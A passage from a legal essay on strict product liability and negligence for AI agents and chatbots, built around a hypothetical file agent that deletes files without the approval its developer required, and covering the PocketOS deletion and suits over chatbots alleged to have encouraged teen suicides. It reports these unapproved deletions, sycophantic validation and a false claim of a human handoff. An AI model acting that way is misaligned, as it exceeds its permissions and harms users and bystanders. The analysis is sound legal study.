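The theory also requires a malfunction, which an injury alone doesn't prove. *Black v. DJO Global, Inc* (Janssen, 2022) discusses Linda Black, a patient who suffered second-degree burns during electrical therapy on her back. She blamed the electrode pads, which the therapist's staff had thrown away. The Idaho Supreme Court refused to infer a defect because burns were a known risk of the treatment. The manual warned of them and required a moist cloth or sponge between the pads and the skin, which the therapist had not used. In Janssen's view, a product has not malfunctioned if it behaves in a way that its maker and user understood was possible.

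A developer that publishes its model's tendency to break instructions could argue that an unapproved deletion is also a known risk. The comparison is imperfect because electricity has to pass through the skin for the therapy to work, which brings some risk of burns, whereas organising documents doesn't require unapproved deletions. The developer could answer that the flexibility that makes a language model useful also makes it fallible. That is a reason to use the model, but not a reason to let it delete files on its own.

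### A bad sample as a badly made product

The deletion is arguably a manufacturing defect because the developer intended the agent to obey the instruction to ask first, and in this run the agent departed from that intent by not asking. If it is a manufacturing defect, the developer can't escape liability by proving that it trained and tested the model well, because care is irrelevant under section 2(a).

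Turner and Richardson found that courts identify a product's intended design from either the manufacturer's specifications or the norm for similar units. Under the California Supreme Court's similar test in Barker v. Lull Engineering (1978), a plaintiff can show either that the product was not the maker's "intended result" or that it did not match "other ostensibly identical units" (Bexis, 2025, Drug & Device Law blog). The deletion seems to meet both criteria because it broke the instruction and differed from the other 19,999 runs.

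An unlucky draw also has most of the features that Turner and Richardson associate with manufacturing defects. Nobody chose it, nobody could see it in advance, and the user could do little about it when it happened. But they also describe manufacturing defects as unavoidable, which fits an unlucky draw less well. Better quality control reduces the number of thin bottles without eliminating them, whereas a permission check outside the model could stop the deletion.

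### Identical copies

The developer answers that every customer receives the same weights and that the sampling step worked as designed. A court that compared one customer's agent with another's would find no difference.

American courts usually call a flaw that every unit shares a design defect. Bexis, who writes from the manufacturers' side, collects more than twenty federal decisions from California to this effect. In one of them, Schwartz v. Wright Medical Technology (2014), the plaintiff argued that a medical device departed from the "intended result" because its maker had not intended the injuries it caused. The court replied that the phrase refers to the result of the manufacturing process, meaning the condition of the device when it left the production line. A customer who argues that the file agent's developer never intended the deletion is making much the same argument.

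In September 2025 a California trial court took a different approach in a case about ranitidine, a heartburn drug sold as Zantac. The plaintiffs had conceded that they could not show that individual products deviated from the design specifications, according to Today's General Counsel's *Zantac Ruling in California Creates “Hybrid Claim”*. The court still let them argue that the manufacturing process had made every pill defective. Bexis considers the order plainly wrong and cites two California appeal decisions that rejected such claims.

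The ranitidine approach would suit language models rather well. A developer writes down the behaviour it wants and then trains a model to produce it, so a plaintiff could describe training as a manufacturing process that left the same flaw in every copy. But a single disputed trial order is weak authority for this approach.

Lawyers had a similar argument about ordinary software in the 1990s. Some thought that only a damaged disk could count as a manufacturing defect, while others included a programmer's failure to follow the software's design. Turner and Richardson concluded that no procedure reliably separates design from manufacture in software. Training a model makes the separation harder still. The law firm McCarter & English writes that nobody can inspect an AI system against its design specifications as they would a physical product, so people judge it by the accuracy of its output.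 The firm suggests that unexpected misbehaviour might therefore count as a design defect.

### What counts as the unit

Both sides agree on the facts of the deletion. They disagree about which things a court should compare:

| If the unit is | The court compares | Result for the file agent |
|---|---|---|
| The model | One customer's copy with other copies | No manufacturing defect, because the copies are identical |
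| The session | One customer's run with other runs | Unclear, because the customer supplied many of the differences |
| The output | One command with other commands | A manufacturing defect, because this command departed from the rule and the norm |

A session is the least convincing choice for what to treat as the product, because it includes the customer's files, requests and permissions, which the developer neither made nor sold. Like a journey in a car, a session is closer to a use of the product than to the product itself.

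Whether the model or the output is the product depends on what the seller supplied. If a café sells a cup of coffee with glass in it, the cup of coffee is the product, and it differs from the café's other cups. If a shop sells a coffee machine that scalds its user once in 20,000 cups, the machine is the product. If every machine of that type does the same, the buyer's complaint is about the design, and the scalding cup is evidence of the flaw.

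The product the customer bought is the file agent as supplied, including the model and the software around it, and each command is something the product does. The Restatement's timing rule supports this view, because the delete command did not exist when the customer acquired the agent. A customer who uses the agent over the internet could argue that the developer distributes each output as the agent produces it. That describes the technology fairly, but the customer is still paying for an agent, not a series of separate commands.

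Garcia v. Character Technologies, a case about a chatbot, supports the same conclusion for a different reason. The court allowed product liability claims about design features, such as weak age checks, but not claims about the chatbot's expressive outputs, as Bexis (2025) describes in an earlier post on how courts treat software. A delete command is less like speech than a chatbot's reply is, so the file agent's developer couldn't rely much on that distinction. But the court did treat the application as the product and its outputs as something else.

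In other businesses, the units could be the outputs themselves. American courts have treated aeronautical charts as products. If a company used a stochastic model to draw charts and sold each one separately, a chart that gave the wrong height for a mountain would be much like a thin bottle. The file agent could also have a true manufacturing defect if, for instance, a faulty memory chip corrupted the weights on one server. Customers whose requests went to that server would be using something that differed from both the design and the other copies.

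If the copy of the model isn't corrupted, a complaint about its output falls mainly under the law of design defects, and plaintiffs seem to agree. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* reports that current suits over chatbots focus on design and failure to warn. In *When the Tool Breaks*, Austin Litle, Morris and Das (2026) propose treating the decision to use a stochastic model for high-stakes legal research as itself a potential design defect. Their example is a lawyer who lost a fee after admitting that the research tool CoCounsel had produced fake quotations. The tool's vendor, Thomson Reuters, wasn't named in any proceeding.

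### Geistfeld's perfection tax

Even with the agent as the unit, "intended design" remains ambiguous. If the design consists of the weights and code, every copy matches it. If it includes the goal of always asking first, every copy falls short, because every copy will sometimes fail to ask. Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, argues that the Third Restatement leads to the second reading for AI safety measures, and that the consequences are bad. His argument in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI* (July 2026) goes as follows:

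1. Lawyers widely assume that strict product liability began as a rule for manufacturing defects. The Third Restatement relies on this assumption and defines those defects as departures from the design, and so from what the maker evidently intended.
2. Nearly all malfunctions in physical products come from manufacturing defects, so the Restatement also treats a malfunction as a departure from the maker's evident intent.
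3. The maker of a physical safety device intends it to respond to particular triggers. If an airbag inflates when its sensors register the specified values and the passenger is still hurt, the airbag has done what its maker intended.
4. Developers usually code AI safety measures as outcomes to prevent, such as "do not crash". What the developer intends is then the safe outcome itself.
5. Every harm that the measure was supposed to prevent is therefore a departure from the developer's intent and counts as a malfunction, even if nobody could have avoided it.
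6. The developer is strictly liable for all of these harms, so it pays whenever a safety measure is less than perfect.

Geistfeld calls this a perfection tax and worries that it discourages safety measures. Suppose one developer instructs its agent never to delete files without asking, and the agent violates that instruction in 1 run in 20,000. A competitor gives no such instruction, and its agent deletes files without asking in 1 run in 100. On this reading, the first developer is liable for every unapproved deletion, while the competitor's agent makes such deletions 200 times as often but violates no stated goal.

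The Restatement gives some support to the step from design to intent. In the Coates decision, Porter quotes an earlier Virgin Islands court's view that section 3 was meant for a product that "fails to perform its manifestly intended function". Asking permission is plausibly such a function for an agent whose maker told it to ask.

The contrast between AI and physical products is the weaker step, because makers of physical products also have outcomes in mind. A company that makes hip implants intends them not to injure patients, but the court in Schwartz still limited the "intended result" to the condition of the device as it left the production line. A court could likewise treat "do not crash" as the purpose of the design rather than part of it. The Restatement's wording would still create a risk of the perfection tax, but courts could avoid it.

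Developers could also avoid liability for a manufacturing defect by specifying a rate of compliance instead of perfect compliance. This possibility supports Geistfeld's wider argument, because liability for the same deletion shouldn't depend on whether an engineer wrote "never" or "99.99%".

Customers of the competitor with no safety instruction could still sue it for negligence or defective design, so the careful developer's disadvantage may be smaller than the example suggests. But those customers would have to prove that the competitor should have done something differently, while the careful developer would be liable without such proof.

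Some scholars would not object to the tax. Pushaw, in *The Original Understanding of Strict Products Liability*, describes the theory of enterprise liability, which holds that businesses should bear the cost of injuries from their products. Bottlers already pay for the 1 bottle in 20,000 that bursts, and supporters of the theory could ask why an AI developer should be treated better. They could remove the bad incentive by making the developer without a safety instruction pay too. However, *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, an article featured on the American Law Institute's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* page, says that broader strict liability would make it substantially more expensive to compensate victims through insurance.

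### A return to section 402A

Geistfeld's remedy is an older rule, section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, which ALI published in 1965. Under the section's text, which Cantu quotes in *Reflections on Section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a seller is liable for physical harm from a product in a defective condition "unreasonably dangerous to the user or consumer or to his property". ALI's comments on the section explain that such a product is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Lawyers call this the consumer expectations test.

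According to Geistfeld, section 402A rests on an implied warranty in tort that a product will not malfunction in a way that defeats consumers' expectations. Unlike a contractual warranty, it protects injured people who have no contract with the seller, and the seller can't disclaim it. On this account, a product malfunctions when it performs more dangerously than consumers would expect, whatever its maker intended. An AI safety measure can fail occasionally without malfunctioning if consumers who were adequately warned of the inherent dangers would expect some failures.

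The history is open to dispute. A reviewer on the law review site Jotwell finds Geistfeld's earlier work on the warranty roots of product liability persuasive. But Pushaw credits the scholar George Priest with showing that states adopted strict liability so quickly from the mid-1960s because leading legal thinkers favoured enterprise liability. If that was the main reason, the original purpose of section 402A could support more liability for AI developers, not less.

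Clune (2024) reports in *The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations* that critics call the consumer expectations test vague and easy for juries to misuse, and that about half the states have dropped or restricted it in favour of weighing a design's risks against its benefits. In *Izzarelli v. R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Company*, Zarella (2016) wanted Connecticut's highest court to replace its existing tests with the Third Restatement's standard for design.

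Most of this criticism concerns designs, about which consumers may have no clear expectations. Malfunctions are easier to judge, since everyone expects a bottle not to explode. Janssen quotes the Idaho court's view that a product "will not ordinarily malfunction within the reasonable contemplation of the consumer" unless it has a defect, so expectations still matter in these cases. AI agents fall somewhere in between, because most users know that chatbots make mistakes, but few have any view on whether an agent told to ask first will fail to ask once in 20,000 runs or once in 200.

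### Warnings, and people who never read them

If expectations set the standard, a developer can lower it by warning people. Geistfeld's test limits this, because the warning must be adequate and concern an inherent danger. A statement that the company accepts no responsibility would not qualify, but a warning that the agent deletes files without asking in about 1 run in 20,000 might, and it could protect the company as well as a disclaimer would.

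Suppose the bottler printed "1 in 20,000 of these bottles explodes" on every label. Buyers would no longer expect perfect safety, yet few judges would excuse the company for that reason. The best explanation is that thin patches are failures in making the bottle and are not inherent in bottled lemonade. Similarly, occasional failure to follow instructions is inherent in the file agent's language model, as it is in all current ones, but unapproved deletion is not inherent in the agent as a whole, because ordinary code can block it. A warning should therefore count for much less when the developer could have added that code.

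A useful warning also includes steps the user can take. The manual in the Idaho case gave therapists instructions for preventing burns. A notice with instructions to keep backups, or not to give the agent access to the customer's only copies, can similarly prevent losses. A notice that gives only the violation rate mostly shifts the loss from the developer to the customer. If courts accepted such a notice without further questions, the makers of the least reliable agents would gain the most from publishing their rates.

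Bystanders are a harder problem. Suppose an accounting firm reads the warning, accepts the risk and lets the agent manage its clients' documents, and the agent deletes one client's only copy of a contract. The client never saw the warning, and neither would a pedestrian hit by a self-driving car. If the buyer's expectations decide the case, these people lose protection because of a warning someone else read.

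Section 402A refers only to harm to users and consumers, and in 1965 the ALI left open whether it also protected others. The California Supreme Court extended strict liability to bystanders in Elmore v. American Motors (1969), reasoning that they need more protection than buyers because they have no chance to choose or inspect the product. A court could combine that reasoning with Geistfeld's test by disregarding warnings that the victim had no chance to see. It would then have to decide what the general public expects of an AI agent, which is close to the question European judges face under their own test.

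For a developer, this would mean that the same failure could be a malfunction when it harms a stranger but not when it harms a customer who had read the warning. That seems odd if a defect is a property of the product, but less odd under a warranty theory, because the customer had information that the stranger lacked.

### The American Law Institute's AI project

The American Law Institute may eventually recommend an answer. Its council approved a project on civil liability for AI in October 2024, and Geistfeld is one of the two Reporters, the scholars who draft the text. When the institute announced the project, Geistfeld explained that it would produce Principles rather than a Restatement because there were too few court decisions to restate. The project concentrates on bodily injury and property damage, so an unauthorised deletion would fall within its main focus only if the lost files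 count as property.

The other Reporter, Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale, puts more weight on negligence, offering a qualified defence of it as the main basis of tort liability for developing and releasing foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products are built on. The two positions are compatible because negligence concerns a developer's conduct, while the consumer expectations test concerns its product. But they would lead lawyers to look for different evidence after an accident.

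The advisers named in the American Law Institute's *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* include judges, academics and people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The institute scheduled an online meeting of advisers and members for 26 June 2026, about a month before Geistfeld's article appeared. Only members and participants can read the drafts. The article presents Geistfeld's own view, which the institute has not adopted.

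## Design defects and the safer alternative

A customer who sues the file agent's developer in tort will usually have to challenge the design that every copy shares. Plaintiffs usually do this by describing a safer version that the developer could have sold instead.

### Section 2(b) and Barker v. Lull

Under section 2(b) of the Restatement (Third), a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided the product's foreseeable risks, and the lack of that alternative makes the product "not reasonably safe". The claimant has to prove both points. An expert will normally have to explain how the alternative would have worked at an acceptable cost, but the claimant does not have to build a prototype or show that the alternative is on sale.

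Courts use a risk-utility test to compare the product's design with the safer alternative. They weigh the probability and severity of the harm against the alternative's effects on the product's price, usefulness, durability and appearance. They also consider warnings and consumers' expectations. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, reports that most American courts use some form of risk-utility test, but that the Restatement's requirement of an alternative design has not been widely adopted.

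The California Supreme Court had made things easier for claimants in Barker v. Lull Engineering (1978). Ray Barker was operating a high-lift loader on sloping ground at a building site when the load began to shift. He jumped out, and falling timber hit him. He argued that the loader should have had stabilising legs, a roll bar and seat belts, among other things. The jury found for the manufacturer, but the court reversed because the trial judge had told jurors to consider whether the loader was unreasonably dangerous for its intended use.

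The court held that a design is defective if the product fails to perform as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect in an intended or reasonably foreseeable use. A design is also defective if it causes the injury and the manufacturer can't prove that its benefits outweigh its risks. Jurors may use hindsight when weighing the benefits against the risks. In Soule v. General Motors (1994), the same court limited the consumer expectations test to products whose safety ordinary users can judge from everyday experience.

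A customer of the file agent could argue under both parts of the test. Ordinary file software has shown "are you sure?" prompts for decades, so people have everyday experience of what a permission setting should do. They have no such experience of how a language model should interpret an odd folder name, and a judge who saw the case as being about that interpretation would apply the risk-benefit part.

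In practice, section 2(b) and Barker differ mainly in who has to produce the evidence. Under section 2(b), the customer has to find a better design and show that it was feasible. In California, once the customer shows that the design caused the loss, the developer has to justify the design. California's rule seems fairer for a language model, since the developer has the logs, test results and cost figures.

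### A design made of probabilities

A loader without a roll bar lacks one on every site. The file agent's flaw appears in 1 run in 20,000, and a single output tells a court very little about the design. The design is the whole distribution of outputs: everything the agent might do in the situations where people use it, with the probability of each. Its expected harm per run is

L(d) = Σₓ q(x) Σₒ p(o | x, d) × h(x, o)

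Here d is the design, q(x) is the share of runs in situation x, p(o | x, d) is the probability that the design produces output o in that situation, and h(x, o) is the resulting harm. An alternative design d′ is worth having if L(d) − L(d′) is greater than its extra cost per run, including anything useful that customers lose.

The developer can't excuse a deletion as bad luck, because the probability of that deletion is part of the design. But the customer can't win just by showing that the deletion happened, since any agent with the power to delete will sometimes do harm. They have to argue about whether a design with a safer distribution of outputs was available at a reasonable cost.

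Some alternatives change what the model is likely to produce. Others leave the model alone and change what its output can do:

| Alternative | Effect | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Further training | Lowers the probability of an unapproved delete command | May alter other behaviour, and nobody knows the result until the training is done |
| A filter on commands | Stops delete commands that match a list or look suspicious | Blocks some wanted deletions and misses unusual ones |
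| A confirmation step in ordinary code | Holds every deletion until the user approves it | Users may approve without reading |
| Narrower permissions | Limits deletion to certain folders, or removes it | The agent can't do some of its work |
| A delay before deletion becomes permanent | Lets users recover files | Costs storage, and some data has to go at once |

The PocketOS deletion shows how a claimant might prove that an alternative was feasible. Railway already delayed deletions made through its dashboard by 48 hours, but not those made through its other deletion route, so it would be hard to argue that a delay was impractical. Courts differ on how far a claimant can also use a later improvement, such as Railway's extension of the delay after the accident. The Federal Rules of Evidence don't allow it as proof of a defect, but do allow it as proof of feasibility if the defendant disputes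 feasibility. California's Supreme Court accepted such evidence in strict liability cases in Ault v. International Harvester (1974).

The customer also has to show that the alternative would probably have prevented this particular loss, and here the choice of alternative matters a great deal. Suppose better training would have halved the violation rate, to 1 in 40,000. The chance that it would have prevented a given deletion is

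1 − (1/40,000) / (1/20,000) = 50%

Civil courts usually require a claimant to show that something is more likely than not, so the customer narrowly fails. The customer could easily meet that standard by pointing to a confirmation step that stops 90% of unapproved deletions. Some American courts reason similarly about drugs and chemicals, looking for evidence that exposure more than doubled the risk of the claimant's illness.

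The 50% figure assumes that this customer's situation was typical. With good logs, an expert could recreate the situation and run both the existing model and the retrained one thousands of times. If the existing model deleted the file in 1% of those runs and the retrained one in 0.1%, there would be a 90% chance that retraining would have prevented the deletion, and the customer would have a case. Without the logs, a claimant is much better off pointing to a missing confirmation step than to retraining that nobody has carried out.

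### What a confirmation step is worth

The following figures are invented. Customers run the file agent a million times a month, and it deletes files without approval in 1 of every 20,000 runs, or 50 times a month. Each unapproved deletion costs the customer $4,000 on average, which adds up to $200,000 a month. A confirmation step would prevent 90% of these deletions, or 45, and save $180,000 a month, or 18 cents a run. If the step costs less than 18 cents a run, it is justified, and a developer that left it out will struggle to defend the design.

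The cost is probably far lower. If one run in 100 involves a deletion, users will see about 10,000 confirmation requests a month, so the step is worth up to $18 per request. Ten seconds of attention from an employee who costs $36 an hour comes to 10 cents.

A developer could object that this calculation leaves out the usefulness lost to delays, but the developer can count only the delays beyond those that a perfectly obedient agent would have caused. An agent working overnight will stop at the first deletion and wait until morning, which matters if it was sold to work unattended. If the delays cost customers $50,000 a month, the break-even figure drops from 18 cents to 13. But the file agent was already supposed to ask before deleting, so there may be hardly any extra delays to count.

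The step can also create new errors. People who see forty requests in a row tend to click "yes" without reading. If that habit reduced the share of bad deletions stopped from 90% to 30%, the saving would fall to $60,000, or 6 cents a run. The violation rate would still look excellent, because carelessly approved deletions don't count as violations. A developer that tracked only violations would therefore think the step had worked while customers kept losing files. A single request covering all forty files, with the unusual ones at the top, would probably work better than forty separate requests.

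The $4,000 covers only the customer's own loss, but a deletion can also harm outsiders, as it did the rental businesses that relied on PocketOS. If each deletion also costs outsiders $2,000, the step prevents another $90,000 of harm a month and is worth 27 cents a run. A developer and its customers have little reason to include outsiders' losses when they negotiate a price. A court applying section 2(b) should include those losses as far as the law protects the outsiders. The economic loss rule may still bar their claims if they lost only money.

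Averages can also mislead. Fifty deletions could cost $200,000 because 49 cost $1,000 each and one, of a live database, cost $151,000. If the step stopped 45 of the small ones but the user approved the large one in an emergency, it would save only $45,000, or 4.5 cents a run. And if every deletion happened in the set-up of one customer, who accounted for 5,000 of the million runs, the developer could install the step only there, where it would be worth $36 a run.

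The savings from different remedies also overlap. A 48-hour delay that let customers recover nine in ten files would save $180,000 by itself, the same as the confirmation step, but only about $18,000 if the product already had that step. A court would do better to compare complete designs. If it considered each missing feature separately, it could conclude that the developer should have spent up to 18 cents a run on each, even though both together would save less than 20 cents a run.

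This approach works tolerably well for files because they have a replacement cost. But the lawsuits now testing how design-defect law applies to language models mostly concern suicides and severe mental illness, and no one will decide those cases by calculating cents per run.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character Technologies runs an app on which people talk to AI characters. Megan Garcia sued the company in Florida after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. According to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, Garcia alleged that the program presented itself as a real person and a lover, and that Setzer's mental health declined severely after he began using it in 2023.

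In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the case to proceed. She held that the app was a product for claims arising from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". The conversations had allegedly done the harm, but in her view they were possible only because of the alleged design defects. Because the company had asked for dismissal, she had to assume that Garcia's factual claims were true. The company also relied on the First Amendment, but the judge was not prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was protected speech, as National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) recounts.

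The judge later declined to certify an immediate appeal, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), and the parties settled. No jury decided whether the app was defective, and no appeals court reviewed the distinction between the app and its expression. Goldman warned in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early victories of this kind might give plaintiffs false hope.

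The judge's distinction is easy to apply to age checks or to the file agent's missing confirmation step, but hard to apply to a trained tendency. A language model's design consists largely of the probabilities it assigns to different expressions, so if training makes a chatbot agree with whatever users write, that tendency is both a feature of the app and a pattern in its expression. A court could treat the tendency as design and each reply as expression, which would fit the technology well. But the jury would still have to read the replies, because they would be the main evidence of the tendency.

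### The cases against OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. He had begun using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024, according to their *First Amended Complaint*. The first of the seven claims in the original *Complaint* (2025) is strict liability for a design defect. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that the Raines rely on the consumer expectations part of the California test, arguing that ChatGPT did not perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect.

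The Raines' lawyers wrote that their son Adam's death was "not a glitch or unforeseen edge case", as quoted in the Daily Journal, and that ChatGPT was "functioning exactly as designed" when it validated whatever he expressed, as quoted by Courthouse News. This is a sensible way to plead the case, because if the harmful replies were typical of the model in long conversations with a distressed user, the Raines do not have to argue about how low a violation rate should be. The file agent's deletions, by contrast, are very rare outputs.

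OpenAI denied in its answer that ChatGPT had caused the death. It argued that Adam had broken its terms of use and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Under Barker, misuse doesn't excuse a manufacturer that could reasonably have foreseen it. The good replies are relevant evidence about the distribution of the chatbot's outputs, but they don't show whether a safer design would have produced fewer bad ones.

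The case is now part of a group of twelve suits from several California counties, which Judge Stephen Murphy of San Francisco Superior Court coordinated under one judge on 3 February 2026 in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. OpenAI supported the request for coordination, and the Raines opposed it. The order stayed the cases until a coordination trial judge was in place and barred further argument over the pleadings in the meantime. It did not address whether ChatGPT is defective.

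The plaintiffs who asked for coordination attack these features of ChatGPT:

- a persistent memory that stores intimate personal details
- mannerisms that imitate human empathy
- sycophancy, meaning a tendency to mirror and affirm the user's emotions
- a push to keep conversations going
- availability at any hour, which can displace human relationships

McGuireWoods (2025) describes another allegation from one of the coordinated cases. Zane Shamblin's parents, who brought the case, allege that ChatGPT displayed a message about handing the conversation to a human when no human was there, and then carried on.

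National Law Review notes that developers may argue that design analysis is unworkable for language models because nobody can trace a particular output to particular programming. This is a good answer to a plaintiff who asks why the model wrote one sentence, but a weak one to most of the items listed above, because an engineer can switch off the memory, end a conversation at a set point or connect the user to a real person without explaining any single reply. Sycophancy is a harder case for the plaintiffs because the alternative is different training, and they would have to show how a differently trained model would have behaved in the same conversations.

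Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) notes that courts increasingly examine particular features in this way instead of deciding whether software in general is a product. It adds that defendants can face heavy costs before trial even if they win, because plaintiffs gain access to internal tests and risk assessments. Those records could be more useful than the verdicts for determining when an output is a defect, since they may show what rates the company measured and which alternatives it rejected.

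Lawyers filed four more private suits against OpenAI in San Francisco on 14 October 2026 and expect them to join the coordinated group, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. His family's lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) allege that ChatGPT led him, unprompted, into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. When KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (2026) appeared on 1 December, the families still did not know whether the law could hold the company responsible.

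Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI on 14 October. They mainly allege that the company made unfounded safety claims, which is closer to a broken promise than to a bad design. But Bernard and Hendrix report that the suits also cover agents that commit computer crimes or act against the user's intention, and that Iowa has a separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. Those parts resemble the case of the file agent much more than the chatbot cases do.

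Some alleged victims never chose to use ChatGPT. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, after conversations with ChatGPT that allegedly fed his delusions. Her estate's suit is in the coordinated group, and his estate sued in federal court. OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss or pause that case because of the state proceedings, but he refused in April 2026, Courthouse News reported. His ruling lets two courts consider the same design claims but does not decide whether those claims are right.

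### Sharkey on why a model is a product

OpenAI's filings describe ChatGPT as a "software based service", according to National Law Review. If the courts agree, the strict liability claims could fail before anyone examines the design, because product liability law covers products, not services. A court in Hangzhou, China, has already treated a chatbot as a service. OpenAI also has an American precedent in *Social Media Cases* (2023), in which a Los Angeles Superior Court judge rejected product liability claims against social media platforms, partly because users of a platform have different experiences of it even though they share an algorithm.

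That reasoning would apply more strongly to a stochastic model, since two people can send it identical requests and get different replies. Catherine Sharkey, a law professor at New York University, argues the opposite, because the code behind ChatGPT is the same for everyone and the company markets it to the general public. She would have courts ask whether the reasons for product liability apply, especially mass production and the risk of widespread harm. Under this approach, an off-the-shelf agent is a product, while one that a supplier has trained on a single law firm's documents may be closer to a service.

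Sharkey's argument is convincing on uniformity. A bottling company's customers don't have a uniform experience either, because only a few bottles explode. But they share a source of risk, as do people who use the same model.

Sharkey also proposes that courts look for the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have prevented the harm at the least expense. In the PocketOS case, this was probably not the model's developer, because retraining the model would have cost far more than adding a delay at Railway or a block in Cursor's code, and would have been less certain to prevent the harm. PocketOS could also have moved its token out of the agent's reach for almost nothing. When several parties could each have prevented an accident cheaply, the principle isn't much help in choosing between them, and a court would probably have to divide the loss.

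Sharkey points out that courts also apply strict liability to component suppliers, so a developer could be liable for a model that makes someone else's agent dangerous. But a model that follows instructions 99.995% of the time is not obviously a defective component. The defect may instead be the product's lack of a confirmation step.

Sharkey also argues that lawsuits bring out information. Drug companies keep learning about side effects after a drug is approved, partly because they can be sued over them, and regulators use what they learn. The same pressure could lead AI developers to measure violation rates in ordinary use and publish them. Sharkey doesn't expect lawsuits to do this alone, and favours combining them with safety reviews before release.

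### Duffourc's risk management defects

Even if courts agree that a model is a product, they still have to decide when it is defective. Mindy Duffourc of Maastricht University argues that existing tests suit defects in a product's fixed condition, such as a cracked wheel, but work badly for a product's behaviour. Negligence law has standards for behaviour, but they apply to people and companies, not products. Legal Theory Blog's *Duffourc on Liability for Product Behavior* (November 2026) describes the proposed solution, a new category of "risk management defects". Duffourc also wants a uniform rule for deciding which digital technologies are products, because courts in different states have classified the same gambling app differently.

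For the file agent, such a category would plausibly shift a court's attention from the deletion to the controls around it. The court could consider whether the agent had a confirmation step, sensible permissions, a way to undo mistakes and a way to detect an increase in violations. It wouldn't need to explain why the model deleted one file, or decide whether the developer's intended design included perfect obedience. An agent with good controls could fail occasionally without being defective, which would avoid Geistfeld's perfection tax.

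One objection is that judging a product by how well its risks were managed in effect brings back negligence, which strict liability was supposed to spare injured people from having to argue. The developer manages those risks, so a judge who decides they were managed badly has more or less decided that the developer was careless.

The objection has merit, but it applies almost equally to existing law. Sharkey describes the ordinary risk-utility test for designs as "negligence-inflected", and a developer that rejects a reasonable alternative design will often have been careless too. Whether liability is still strict in any respect depends on the evidence that a court accepts. Suppose one developer holds and documents fifty risk meetings, then sells an agent with no confirmation step. Another holds no meetings but copies a competitor's product, which happens to have an excellent confirmation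 step. A court that examines the products will find the first agent defective and the second not. If the court instead accepts the meeting minutes as a defence, the new category is no different from negligence.

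## Negligence and the duty to warn of known errors

A company is negligent if it owes someone a duty of care, fails to take reasonable care, and causes a kind of harm it should have foreseen. Unlike a defect claim, which concerns the product, a negligence claim concerns the company's conduct. Suppose two developers sell identical file agents, each of which deletes something without asking in 1 run in 20,000. The first developer ran 200,000 tests, saw about ten unapproved deletions and released the agent anyway, with no permission check. The second hired a respected laboratory, which reported no deletions because of a fault in its equipment. Either both agents are defective or neither is, but only the first developer ignored a known danger.

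In a negligence claim, courts judge a developer's decisions by what it knew, or ought to have known, when it made them. The jury is not supposed to use hindsight, although a California jury can do so when it weighs a design's benefits against its risks. A developer can't defend itself by saying it didn't know about a problem that reasonable testing would have revealed. A trial of 1,000 runs, which would probably miss the file agent's deletions, might be enough for an agent that drafts emails, but not for one that can delete a live database. Negligence law therefore gives a developer less reason to avoid looking for faults than the American Law Institute's proposed warranty against known hidden defects does.

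### Foreseeing a deletion that nobody could predict

The file agent's developer could not have known which run would go wrong, but negligence law requires it to foresee only the kind of harm. In Hughes v Lord Advocate (1963), Post Office workers had left an open manhole in an Edinburgh street with paraffin lamps around it. Two boys took a lamp inside, it fell, and an explosion badly burned one of them. Nobody could have expected an explosion, but the House of Lords held that burns from a lamp were foreseeable and that this was enough. Likewise, a developer that knows its agent's violation rate can foresee lost files, even if it can't predict which folder name the agent will misread or when.

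Someone who foresees a harm isn't always obliged to prevent it. In Bolton v Stone (1951), a batsman hit a cricket ball out of the ground and it struck Bessie Stone on the road outside. Balls had reached that road about six times in thirty years. The club knew more balls could reach the road, but the House of Lords held that the chance of hitting anyone was small enough for a reasonable club to ignore.

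The Privy Council narrowed that rule in The Wagon Mound (No. 2) (1967), an appeal from Australia. A ship's crew had let furnace oil leak into Sydney Harbour, where it caught fire and damaged other ships. The judges accepted that ignition had been unlikely. But they held that a reasonable person ignores a small risk only for a good reason, such as the expense of removing it, and stopping the leak would have cost nothing.

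The file agent's case is much closer to the leaking ship than to the cricket club. Its developer would prefer the cricket club comparison, and could point out that each run has only a 0.005% chance of an unapproved deletion. But the developer's decision to leave out a permission check affected every run. At a million runs a month, the developer can expect more than one unapproved deletion a day, and the check is inexpensive.

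Many American courts make the same comparison with a formula from United States v. Carroll Towing (1947). A defendant is careless if it failed to take a precaution whose burden, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the loss, L. This is the same arithmetic as the risk-utility test for designs, so with the same figures a confirmation step for the file agent is again worth up to 18 cents a run. The figures can differ, because in a negligence case the court uses those the developer had, or should have had, at the time.

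### What a warning has to do

A seller must also warn people about dangers that it knows of, or should know of, and that they are unlikely to recognise themselves. Under section 2(c) of the Restatement (Third), a product is defective if reasonable instructions or warnings could have reduced its foreseeable risks and their absence leaves it "not reasonably safe". Although the section describes a product defect, courts apply it much like negligence, asking what a reasonable seller would have told people.

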